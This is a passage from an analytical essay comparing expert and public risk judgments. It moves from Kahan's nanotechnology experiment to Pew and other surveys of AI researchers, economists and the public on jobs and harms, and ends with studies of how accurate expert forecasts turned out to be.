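The working paper describes the results as strongly confirming cultural cognition, but the evidence is weaker than that. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so make statistical significance easier to reach. If the 350 readers divided evenly, there were fewer than 90 of each type. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.9 points, each shift of 0.16 is only about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be chance. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians moved 0.32 points relative to each other, which is about 2.1 standard errors. Part of that may also be chance, because among people who had not read the paragraphs, the egalitarian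 communitarians happened to be slightly more favourable than the hierarchical individualists. Among people who had read them, the two types were 0.24 points apart on a scale that spans 3 points.

In the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*, John Gastil, a member of the team, suggested that the divide might grow as nanotechnology became more prominent, with attitudes splitting along the same lines as those on nuclear power or climate change. Nanotechnology never became that prominent, so his prediction was never tested.

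### Why familiar people were more favourable

In earlier polls, people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it more, which seemed to support the deficit model. Kahan's data showed the same link. Among people who had read only the definition, 81 percent of those already familiar with nanotechnology expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest. If familiarity caused the approval, information should have made unfamiliar people more favourable, but their average was 2.51 with or without the paragraphs.

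Kahan and colleagues also found that people familiar with nanotechnology worried less about guns, mad cow disease, nuclear power, the internet, pornography and gay marriage. Learning about nanotechnology can't explain less worry about something as unrelated as gay marriage. Something else must make certain people both less worried about many supposed dangers and more inclined to read about new technology, and individualism appears to be part of it. The researchers calculated that a white man with a doctorate and strongly individualist values had a 63 percent chance of being familiar with nanotechnology, compared with 10 percent for an African American who was average in every other respect. In the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan said that people who are enthusiastic about technology tend to learn about new technologies before others do.

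This is good evidence against the simple version of the deficit model, in which a leaflet would be enough to persuade the public. It is weaker evidence about the effect of deep knowledge, because participants read only two paragraphs. They also read there that the research was inconclusive, which gave them no particular reason to feel reassured.

The experiment also suggests that much of the rise in worry after Hart's briefing may have come from undecided people who picked a side when asked again. Kahan's team adapted its paragraphs from an earlier Hart poll but gave them to a separate group instead of questioning the same people twice, and this similar information did not change the average answer. Kahan's question offered no middle answer, and 36 percent of those who read only the definition said the risks would be greater, so fewer people were left undecided. This weakens the suggestion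 that short descriptions made the Swiss public more worried than the experts.

### Could values separate experts from the public?

The people in Kahan's sample who were most likely to know about nanotechnology resembled the white men who were relaxed about risk in the 1994 survey by Flynn, Slovic and Mertz. Many senior scientists did too. If those scientists were also more individualist than the public, cultural cognition would help to explain why they saw less risk. But scientists do not necessarily share one outlook, and disagreements about regulation among the nanoscientists surveyed in 2007 partly followed their economic views.

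Kahan's figures suggest that values could account for only a small gap between scientists and the public. If every scientist were a hierarchical individualist who had read the two paragraphs, their average would be 2.81, compared with 2.65 for everyone who read them, a difference of 0.16 on the four-point scale. Years of choosing reading that suits their values might widen the gap. But these values should make people less worried about both toxic particles and lost jobs, whereas the American scientists were more worried than the public about health. Cultural cognition is better supported as an explanation of disagreements among the public.

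A direct test would be to give scientists and the public the same paragraph about a technology's benefits, then ask both groups to rate its risks. If the scientists' ratings fell as much as the public's, warmer feelings about their field could partly explain why they rate its risks lower than the public does. If the scientists' ratings barely changed, their knowledge would be the more likely explanation.

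## Surveys of AI researchers and the public, on jobs and other harms

Most comparisons of AI experts with the public are surveys, not experiments of this kind. The closest to the 2007 nanotechnology study are two surveys that Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran in 2024 and published in April 2025 as *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. In these surveys, 64 percent of the public thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 39 percent of the experts. As in 2007, the public worried more about jobs than the experts did. The pattern was less consistent when Pew asked about particular occupations.

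### Who answered Pew's questions

Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from its standing panel and 1,013 experts. All the experts and nearly all the adults answered online, so differences in survey method affect Pew's comparison less than that of the 2007 nanotechnology survey, in which the public answered by telephone and the scientists on paper.

Pew Research Center counted people as AI experts if they lived in the United States, worked on AI or a related subject, and had presented or published at one of 21 conferences in 2023 or 2024. It chose technical meetings such as NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, as well as business fairs and conferences on ethics, law and government. The 2007 team, by contrast, sought authors whose work other scientists cited. Pew's definition covers both a company director who gave a sales talk and a lawyer who studies the harms of AI, and their answers might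 well pull the average in opposite directions.

For its survey of experts, Pew emailed 7,933 people, and about 13 percent took part. Trial invitations had drawn so few answers that Pew added a $25 gift card. For its survey of the public, Pew invited members of an existing panel, and 91 percent took part. But most people had refused to join the panel or had dropped out of it, and counting them lowers the response rate to 3 percent. Pew weights the public's answers so that the sample matches the adult population on sex, race, education, party and other traits. It could not weight the experts' answers this way because nobody has reliable figures on the whole profession.

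### Jobs in general and jobs in particular

Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*, a chapter of the same report, gives the percentages of the public and of experts who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

| Fewer jobs over 20 years | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| In the country as a whole | 64% | 39% |
| For cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| For journalists | 59% | 60% |
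| For truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| For lawyers | 23% | 38% |
| For teachers | 43% | 31% |

The experts' expectation that many occupations would shrink is compatible with their being fairly calm about the total number of jobs. Suppose a supermarket replaces ten cashiers with cameras and lowers its prices, and its customers spend what they save in restaurants, which hire ten waiters. There are then fewer cashiers but as many jobs as before. Many of the experts may have reasoned this way, since a third of them thought AI would make little difference to the number of jobs and 19 percent thought it would lead to more. Among the public, the figures were 14 and 5 percent.

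The gap on truck drivers probably comes from different beliefs about what AI can do. Fifty-one percent of the experts thought AI would drive passengers better than people do, compared with 19 percent of the public. The public's uncertainty can't fully explain the gap, because even if all 21 percent who were unsure about truck drivers had said "fewer jobs", the public's figure would have risen only to 54 percent.

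Like the chemist with the tyre coating, an AI engineer knows more about what the product can do than about its effect on total employment. The 39 percent therefore reflects expertise less than the 62 percent does. Whether schools will employ fewer teachers also depends partly on budgets. Some members of the public may have expected schools to cut staff whether or not the software taught well, though Pew did not ask for reasons.

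The groups also differed in how concerned they were about job losses. Pew Research Center reports that 56 percent of the public were extremely or very concerned, compared with 25 percent of the experts. Since 39 percent of the experts expected fewer jobs, at least 14 percent must have expected this without being highly concerned. That is more than a third of the experts who expected fewer jobs, while the equivalent minimum for the public is an eighth. Brauner's German academics similarly thought AI would probably destroy many jobs but did not rate this as bad overall.

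The experts may have felt secure, since 76 percent of them said AI was more likely to benefit than to harm them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. People who expect to gain from a change in the economy may find it easier to believe that others will find new work.

The public has since become more pessimistic. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 expected fewer jobs. The largest rise was among adults under 30, from 61 to 73 percent. Pew did not survey experts that year, and the 39 percent from 2024 appears to be the latest expert answer to this question. Experts may also have changed their minds since then, so the 32-point difference between the two figures should not be reported as the current gap.

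### Other harms in Pew's surveys

Pew asked how concerned people were about some harms and, for others, what effect AI was likely to have. In the table, "highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about lost jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
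| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Expect AI to harm the news people get | 51% | 56% |
| Expect AI to harm elections | 50% | 61% |
| Expect AI to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |

Experts and the public largely agreed about elections, news and false information, though experts were slightly more pessimistic on all three. The 11-point gap on elections is too large to be due to chance. But 23 percent of the public were unsure about AI's effect on elections, and excluding them raises the pessimistic share of the public from 50 to 65 percent. The gap may therefore exist only because experts were more willing to give an answer.

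Forty-six percent of the experts called major harm to humans unlikely, compared with 18 percent of the public. The phrase "major harm" could cover anything from a series of fatal accidents to human extinction, so the figures don't measure belief in any particular disaster. In the 2007 survey, the public was also about twice as likely as the scientists to expect trouble from self-replicating robots, the most dramatic harm listed, though far fewer people in either group expected it.

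A lack of control might help to explain the public's worry, but probably not much of the gap between the public and experts. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew Research Center, told the podcast host Wiblin in September 2025 that people had chosen to use the internet and smartphones, whereas many do not know when they are dealing with AI. In the studies of dread, risks that people did not choose and could not control scored worst. But Pew found that experts felt much the same about control as the public did. Among experts, 46 percent said they had little or no control over AI in their lives, compared with 59 percent of the public, and more than half of each group wanted more control.

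About 56 percent of the experts and 60 percent of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Where the experts worked seems to have affected their trust in companies. Among those at universities, 60 percent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at companies. Toxicologists' views on chemicals differed by employer in much the same way.

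### Men and women among the experts

Among the experts Pew surveyed, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The difference was smaller among the public, at 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women. Female experts were also far more worried than male experts about data misuse, bias and inaccurate information, but men and women were similarly worried about job losses.

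These figures partly answer Rowe and Wright's objection that gaps between experts and the public may come from the make-up of the groups. Judging from the percentages, about a quarter of the experts were women. If half had been, about 50 percent of the experts would have expected a positive effect, instead of 56 percent. That is still about three times the public's 17 percent, and even the female experts were more hopeful than the men among the public. A more even balance of men and women would have changed the experts' answer on lost jobs very little. Pew's published comparison does not adjust for income or education, so those could still explain part of the gap.

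### What 4,260 researchers said

A much larger survey found more agreement about harms. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024. The team, at University College London, took names from an online archive of research papers, so an expert here is anyone who had written or co-written a paper in an AI-related category since 2020. The respondents came from 92 countries, 77 percent worked in universities, and 81 percent were men.

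The team copied some questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. One was about the ways AI "could" have a negative impact on people's lives, similar to the 2007 surveys' wording about what nanotechnology "may" lead to. Researchers and the public chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

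Researchers and the public disagreed much more about benefits. Under 1 percent of researchers said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the public. Nine percent of researchers thought that the risks outweighed the benefits, as did 28 percent of the public.

The two surveys are only loosely paired, because the researchers answered a year after the public and most of them did not live in Britain. AI was constantly in the news during that year. The team found no substantial differences between its British researchers and the rest on the main issues, which addresses the difference in nationality, but this comparison doesn't account for the year between the surveys.

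### A response rate of 7.6 percent

The team invited 99,516 authors to take the survey. Of these, 7,595 started it, and the paper reports this 7.6 percent as its response rate. Only 5,318 finished, and the team analysed the answers of 4,260 of them, about 4 percent of the people invited.

A large number of replies doesn't make up for a low response rate. A random sample of 4,260 people would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, but these people chose whether to take part. The survey asked researchers to say in their own words what "one thing" most worried them. Fewer than 4 percent of those invited gave a usable answer, and the team classed 3.4 percent of the 3,718 usable answers as being about existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. The figure for everyone invited depends almost entirely on the people who didn't answer. It would be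 5.9 percent if 6 percent of them would have named existential risk, and 1.1 percent if 1 percent would have.

Any error could go in either direction, because a researcher who fears for humanity might welcome a chance to say so or might be tired of the subject. Either way, the survey is better evidence that AI researchers hold a wide range of worries than of exactly how many hold each one.

### What a single top worry measures

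The free-text answers were very scattered. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent), while existential risk accounted for 3 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues present that last figure as a corrective to a public debate that, in their view, gives extreme threats too much attention. They take the answers to mean that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology.

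Asking researchers to name their greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think each harm is. If 100 researchers were all certain that criminals will use AI for fraud, and also thought AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, all 100 might still answer "fraud" because they are sure of it and it is already happening. The survey would then record no worry about extinction. Someone else might name extinction because it would be so terrible, while putting the chance at one in a thousand.

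The same goes for jobs. Some of the 93 percent of researchers who did not name them may still expect job losses, so Pew's 39 percent and this 7 percent could easily come from the same group of people.

The total for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for advanced AI (2.0 percent), human disempowerment (1.0 percent), and alignment and control (4.0 percent), which is about keeping AI in line with human values. Adding these to existential risk gives up to 10.4 percent, about the same as malicious use. However, many of the alignment answers were arguably about ordinary software that makes bad decisions, so they may not belong in that total.

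A 2023 survey asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability of a disaster. O’Donovan and colleagues object that it treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. That is a reasonable complaint about how people use the answers, but asking researchers how worried they are still doesn't show how likely they think a disaster is.

Fifty-one percent of the researchers also agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the survey did not define, is inevitable. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they see AI as just another technology. Those who agreed were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent versus 1 percent) and less likely to name hype (2 percent versus 10 percent).

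Researchers in companies named jobs slightly more often than other researchers did, by 9 percent to 7. If working for a company led people to play down the harm the company might do, they would be expected to name jobs less often. However, company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI.

O'Donovan and colleagues also take their results as support for the idea behind MacKenzie's certainty trough, that people closest to a technology are the least certain about it. But the results show only that researchers disagree with one another. To test the trough, they would have had to compare researchers with people one step removed, such as managers who buy AI systems and rely on what the developers tell them.

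### High risk and high benefit together

Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) compared 2,352 AI scientists with a public sample in *AI scientists’ and lay publics’ views of AI’s social impacts*. They used latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers. This method can distinguish researchers who see little risk and little benefit from those who see a great deal of both, which a single question about whether risks outweigh benefits cannot do. O’Donovan and colleagues give the size of each group.

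| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists was the ambivalent, who saw both high risks and high benefits. If "sceptical" means high risk and low benefit, and "positive" means the opposite, the table shows that scientists and the public differed widely on AI's benefits but very little on its risks. About 50 percent of the scientists (40.9 percent ambivalent plus 9.5 percent sceptical) and 47 percent of the public saw high risks, while 62 percent of the scientists and 26 percent of the public saw high benefits.

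In *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation that seems to be the basis of the article, Bao (2022) states directly that scientists and the public perceive similar risks but scientists perceive more benefit. Dietram Scheufele, who led the 2007 nanotechnology survey, sat on the dissertation committee. The dissertation is from July 2022, so if the article uses the same data, the scientists answered before ChatGPT came out that November. The response rate was 8 percent, about as low as in the London survey.

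The ambivalent scientists are hard to explain with the affect heuristic, as were the nanoscientists' mixed expectations about the environment. People who know a subject well may be better able to judge its benefits and risks separately, although one in five members of the public did so too.

Brauner's team found that German AI academics saw noticeably less risk than the public did, which does not fit Bao's result. However, the German sample was small, and several of the survey's scenarios were catastrophes that the experts thought very unlikely. Bao asked how likely AI was to have various effects. Despite its faults, the London survey is closer to Bao's result, since the two groups agreed about the main harms but differed widely on benefits.

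### Values and attitudes to AI

Kahan's experiment suggested that values shape how people take in news about nanotechnology. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, applied the same two value scales to AI and also measured general caution about risk and distrust of new technology. In April and May 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had just taken a graduate course in AI at Georgia Tech. The students stand in for experts. Almost all had worked in a technical field, but technical work and one course are a lower bar than publishing research, and these students may know much less about AI than the conference speakers Pew surveyed.

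All four values were important in explaining attitudes to AI. The team asked about AI in general and about six uses, including the automation of work, medical diagnosis and weapons. Perceived benefit affected whether people supported the use of AI but not whether they wanted it governed. The students were more supportive of using AI than the public was, but no more supportive of regulating it.

Among the nanoscientists surveyed in 2007, general views of the benefits also made no significant difference to support for regulation. Both studies suggest that showing people how useful AI is would not reduce the demand for rules, although companies sometimes hope it will.

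These findings depend on the team's assumption that believing AI is beneficial can lead people to support it, but that supporting AI cannot lead them to believe it is beneficial. The experiments on the affect heuristic suggest that support may well influence belief. If it does, the team's model treats an effect of people's support as its cause.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also cite earlier polls in which blue-collar workers were more likely than others to expect AI to reduce employment. These polls provide some of the evidence that was missing for nanotechnology, where nobody had compared people whose jobs were at risk with people whose jobs were secure. But city dwellers and political liberals were also more likely to expect job losses, and their jobs were not obviously at greater risk.

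### How far the nanotechnology pattern recurs

| Survey | Who counted as an expert | Experts | Share of those invited | Public comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, nanotechnology | Authors whose papers others cited | 363 | 39.5% | Same questions, same months |
| Pew Research Center | Authors and speakers at 21 conferences | 1,013 | 13% | Same questions, overlapping months |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors in an online archive | 4,260 | 4% | Some questions from earlier British surveys |
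| Bao and colleagues | Authors of AI articles | 2,352 | 8% | Separate public sample |
| O’Shaughnessy and colleagues | Students after a graduate AI course | 425 | no figure | Parallel survey, same months |

Pew's AI surveys, which are the closest in design to the 2007 surveys, clearly show the public worrying more than experts about jobs, as it did in 2007. Experts were again more hopeful about benefits in every survey that measured this. There is no clear counterpart to the nanoscientists' greater worry about health. The closest are false information and elections, about which AI experts were at most slightly more worried than the public.

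Scheufele and colleagues thought that nanoscientists worried more about health than the public did because the safety debate had stayed among scientists and officials. AI's risks have had much more publicity. Yam said that a notable share of the people who described these risks in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and she could not recall a film that portrayed a smartphone as a threat. If experts worry more than the public only when the public has not heard about the risks, AI should show little of this pattern, and that is roughly what Pew found. This does not prove the explanation, because nanotechnology and AI differ in many other ways.

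A paired survey might find experts much more worried than the public about harms that specialists know well but newspapers seldom cover. One such harm is the damage to future AI systems when developers train them on text that other AI systems wrote, which 0.3 percent of the London researchers named as their greatest worry.

### What economists expect

The nanotechnology studies left out labour economists. Several teams have now questioned economists about AI, though not always specialists in labour. The most detailed study is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 working paper by Karger and colleagues. The team questioned 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, according to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting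 the Economic Effects of AI*, the team also questioned 401 members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026.

The middle forecast in every group, including the public, was that AI would advance substantially by 2030 and that the share of adults in the labour force would fall only slightly, about as much as an ageing population alone would cause. Pew's wide gap is compatible with these forecasts because Pew asked only whether there would be more jobs, fewer or about the same, while Karger and colleagues asked for amounts. Someone who expects a loss of one job in 200 and someone who expects a loss of one in three would both answer "fewer" to Pew's question.

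The agreement may also be partly artificial. A middle forecast doesn't show the extreme ones, and members of the public who have never thought about labour force participation may give a number close to the current one for lack of a better idea. The study is still a reason not to read Pew's 64 percent as a prediction of mass unemployment.

The economists were more concerned about very fast progress in AI. They gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI could do years of research in days, and expected labour force participation in that case to fall from about 62 percent to 59.3 percent by 2030. Experts disagreed much more about how such systems would affect the economy than about how soon they would arrive. AI researchers' technical knowledge would not settle that disagreement.

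Economists and the public differed far more about remedies. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that 57.1 percent of the public supported a federal programme guaranteeing a job to any adult who wanted one, compared with 13.7 percent of the economists. Majorities of both groups favoured retraining (78.5 and 71.8 percent). An economist may reject a job guarantee because of its cost or side effects and still expect as many layoffs as its supporters do.

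Other polls of economists are inconclusive. Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) describes even the experts in a May 2026 poll of American economists as "rather unsure". In mid-2026, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company, asked a panel of economists how AI would affect employment over the following year. Fifty-two percent expected at least a mild drag, 35 percent a net gain and 13 percent no effect. The share of pessimists was higher than among Pew's AI experts, but Indeed asked about one year and Pew about 20. None of these polls asked economists Pew's question, so it is not known whether they would side with the AI experts or with the public.

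Economists seem to take the danger more seriously than they used to. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, notes that most had been sceptical of claims that AI was behind recent layoffs and graduate unemployment, but were beginning to accept that it could soon disrupt the job market. In July 2026 hundreds of economists, along with computer scientists and some AI company executives, signed an open letter saying that institutions "must act now", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The letter shows that concern about jobs is respectable among economists, but not how common it is, because it lists only people who agreed with it.

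## How expert and public judgments compare with what happened

Surveys record what economists, AI researchers and the public expect, but finding out which group judges better requires comparing their answers with what happened. Few researchers had done this for risk when Rowe and Wright reviewed the field in 2001. Two studies did so soon afterwards, one with insurance underwriters and one with helicopter pilots. Judgments about nanotechnology and AI are harder to check because much of the outcome is still unknown or was never counted.

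### Underwriters and causes of death

Underwriters decide what an insurance policy should cost, so death rates are part of their work. In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) asked underwriters and university students how likely people were to die from various life-threatening events. These questions were about frequency, so an answer could be right or wrong, whereas the "risk" scores in *Rating the Risks* could also reflect dread or unfairness.

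The underwriters did slightly better than the students on several measures. Both groups put the events in roughly the right order, but they tended to overestimate the numbers and underestimate the ratios between them. For example, if one disease kills 1,000 people a year in some country and another kills 10, a respondent who guesses 3,000 and 300 has the order right but has overestimated both and shrunk the ratio from 100 to 10. Both groups also overestimated how often a condition kills the people who have it.

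The experts in *Rating the Risks* looked far more accurate than lay people, but Wright and colleagues give reason to doubt that the advantage is always so large. Underwriters also had better statistics to learn from than anyone who judges a new technology. But students are younger and better educated than the general public, so underwriters might have beaten a random sample of adults by more.

### Pilots and trainees

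In *Aviation Risk Perception* (2004), Thomson, Önkal and colleagues compared 36 experienced pilots, who had flown 2,412 hours on average, with 28 trainees, who had flown 55. All 64 were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and army aviation school, so the groups differed mainly in experience. The researchers could not match the groups by age; the pilots averaged about 34 and the trainees about 23.

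Each man rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the ratings with how often each kind appeared in the incident record. These are six of the 13:

| Incident | Share of recorded incidents | Pilots' average rating | Trainees' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdstrike | 0% | 30.3 | 46.3 |
| Electric system failure | 0% | 29.6 | 49.8 |
| Lightning strike | 0% | 48.5 | 68.9 |
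| Tail rotor shaft breakage | 3.7% | 81.3 | 74.8 |
| Power drop | 11.1% | 58.5 | 59.7 |
| Hitting a wire, water or the ground in very low flight | 11.1% | 81.0 | 82.0 |

The correlation between each man's ratings and the record averaged 0.29 among the pilots and −0.04 among the trainees, so the trainees' ratings bore almost no relation to how often things went wrong. Much of the pilots' advantage seems to come from knowing which causes of accidents are rare. Thomson and colleagues suggest that trainees overestimate rare causes because instructors discuss them about as much as common ones.

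Even so, 0.29 is a weak correlation, which explains only about 8 percent of the variation. One reason is that the pilots considered how bad an incident would be when they rated its risk. A broken tail rotor shaft is uncommon, but they gave it their highest rating. Among equally frequent incidents, they gave higher ratings to those they thought more likely to injure or kill.

The record is also short. The published percentages are all multiples of about 1.23, which suggests that it covers only 81 incidents. If lightning's true share of incidents were 3.6 percent, a record of 81 incidents would contain no lightning strikes about one time in 20. The trainees may therefore have been less wrong about lightning than they appear.

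Thomson and colleagues also gave the men five scenarios, such as whether to pick up casualties after a generator had failed. Those with more flying hours chose the risky option more often. Age may explain part of this. But a person can evidently judge dangers more accurately and also be more willing to accept them, so an expert's advice to go ahead may reflect his own willingness to take risks as well as his knowledge.

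### When experts have an advantage

Fergus Bolger and George Wright proposed in 1994 that expert judgment is likely to be good when two conditions hold. The task must resemble what the experts do at work (ecological validity), and the experts must be able to learn from accurate data and from finding out how their earlier judgments turned out (learnability). If either condition is missing, performance is likely to be poor, and if both are missing, there is no reason to expect professionals to do better than beginners.

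Weather forecasters meet both conditions. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts she can check whether it rained on about 70 percent of the days she gave that figure. Pilots get less frequent feedback because accidents are rare. The Turkish army made up for this by investigating each accident and sending a report to every unit. Thomson and colleagues add that the chance of a hydraulic failure, for example, stays much the same for years, so old reports remain useful.

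A new technology offers little of this. There are few accidents to investigate, diseases that develop slowly have not had time to appear, and the product may change before anyone has learned from the last version. The entries below apply Bolger and Wright's conditions to the studies of nanotechnology and AI, and are rough judgments rather than measurements.

| Judgment | Like the expert's daily work? | Usable feedback? |
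|---|---|---|
| Nanoscientists on whether a material works | Yes | Yes, from experiments |
| Nanoscientists on health effects in 2007 | Partly | Very little |
| Nanoscientists on lost jobs | No | Almost none |
| AI researchers on next year's test scores | Yes | Yes, within months |
| AI researchers on jobs in 20 years | No | None yet |
| Labour economists on jobs in 20 years | Partly | Only from earlier technologies |

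There was never much reason, then, to expect nanoscientists or AI researchers to predict job losses better than the public. There is more reason to expect it of labour economists, but they can check few 20-year forecasts in a career, and the lessons of past technologies may not apply to a new one.

### What toxicologists found about nanomaterials

The best evidence on the health problems that worried American scientists in 2007 concerns carbon nanotubes. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues in Edinburgh injected nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight tubes caused inflammation and lesions like those that long asbestos fibres cause, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified one type, MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans based on animal studies. It found too little evidence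 to classify the others. Japanese researchers later reported lung cancers in rats that had inhaled MWCNT-7 for two years.

These experiments show that some nanotubes can do serious harm at some dose. Nobody has a good count of how many people they have harmed. Cancers from asbestos usually take decades to appear, so most people who began handling nanotubes in the 2000s would still be healthy even if the tubes were as dangerous as asbestos. Employers have also had the kind of warnings that workers at asbestos manufacturers never got in time, and precautions may have prevented some of the harm.

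Titanium dioxide is a less clear case. Manufacturers had used this white pigment in sweets and sauces since the 1960s, and part of the powder consists of nanoparticles. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority said it could no longer consider the additive safe because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The European Union banned the additive from food the next year. Regulators in Britain and Canada reviewed the evidence and continued to allow it.

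The ban gives some support to the view of the Australian public, who were much more likely than academics to see a risk in nanotechnology in food. But it was based on doubt about safety, without proof that anyone had fallen ill. On sunscreen, which worried the Swiss public more than the experts, later evidence supports the experts. In 2013 the EU's scientific committee on consumer safety concluded that titanium dioxide nanoparticles in sunscreen were safe on the skin, though it did not extend this conclusion to sprays that people might inhale.

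The American scientists' concern about health has proved fairly well founded. When toxicologists later did the research that had been missing, they found real hazards in some materials. The scientists' concern can't be judged more precisely because the survey had no questions about how likely or severe the problems would be. The result also does not show that the scientists had special insight, since few of them studied toxicity.

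### No count of nanotechnology's jobs

In 2001 Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation expected nanotechnology to need about two million workers worldwide by 2015. In 2004 Lux Research forecast ten million manufacturing jobs by 2014. The forecasts probably differ mostly because they used different definitions of a nanotechnology job. Any definition would include a chemist who makes nanotubes, but only a broad one would include a worker who fits bumpers containing a few grams of them.

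For the same reason, no good measure shows whether either forecast came true. American statisticians added an industry category for nanotechnology research and development in 2017, but the category excludes the factories where most of the promised jobs would have been.

Lost jobs are even harder to trace. A firm that closes a workshop because customers prefer a new material does not report "nanotechnology" as the cause. American factories lost more than two million jobs between the end of 2007 and early 2010, soon after the surveys, but that was during a severe recession. Economists would have noticed if nanotechnology had put millions of people out of work, but they could easily have missed a loss or gain of a few thousand jobs. Neither the public's greater worry about jobs in 2007 nor the scientists' lesser worry has therefore been confirmed or refuted.

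### Forecasts of AI progress

AI gives forecasters more to learn from, at least on technical questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters to predict developments in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Skill at forecasting apparently made up for a lack of specialist knowledge. Because there were so few questions, spread over several subjects, the result is weak evidence about AI forecasts alone.

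The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel that puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Two questions used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. An AI's "80 percent time horizon" is the length of task that it completes 80 percent of the time.

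| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80 percent time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Somewhat or very positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The first two rows give each group's median, or middle, forecast. When the survey opened, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast for December. The experts' forecast was only 18 minutes above the new result and the superforecasters' 24 minutes above it, with more than seven months to go, so both were very probably too low as well, though by less than the public's.

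The forecasts for eight hours look slow too. Going from 3.1 to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. The experts' median forecast of the end of 2030 implies around three and a half years per doubling, and the public's forecast of 2037 implies more than eight. The horizon had doubled during the three weeks of the survey, though because of one unusually strong model. Progress would have to slow a great deal for the public to be right.

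Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress instead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that they expected a higher score on one benchmark, or standard set of test problems, than any model reached. Epoch AI advises against reading much into this. Together, the models it had run had solved 87 percent of the problems at least once, so the miss may have been partly chance.

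Experts and superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's importance. In both 2025 and 2026, the panel rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Superforecasters who answered both times raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89, experts from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public only from 7.18 to 7.25. This suggests that the superforecasters in particular thought they had been too cautious, though these are still forecasts, not outcomes.

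Experts also disagree widely with one another. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. Most of the forecasts also fell far short of AI company heads' warnings about superintelligence. Those executives are experts too by most definitions, so at least one group of experts will be badly wrong.

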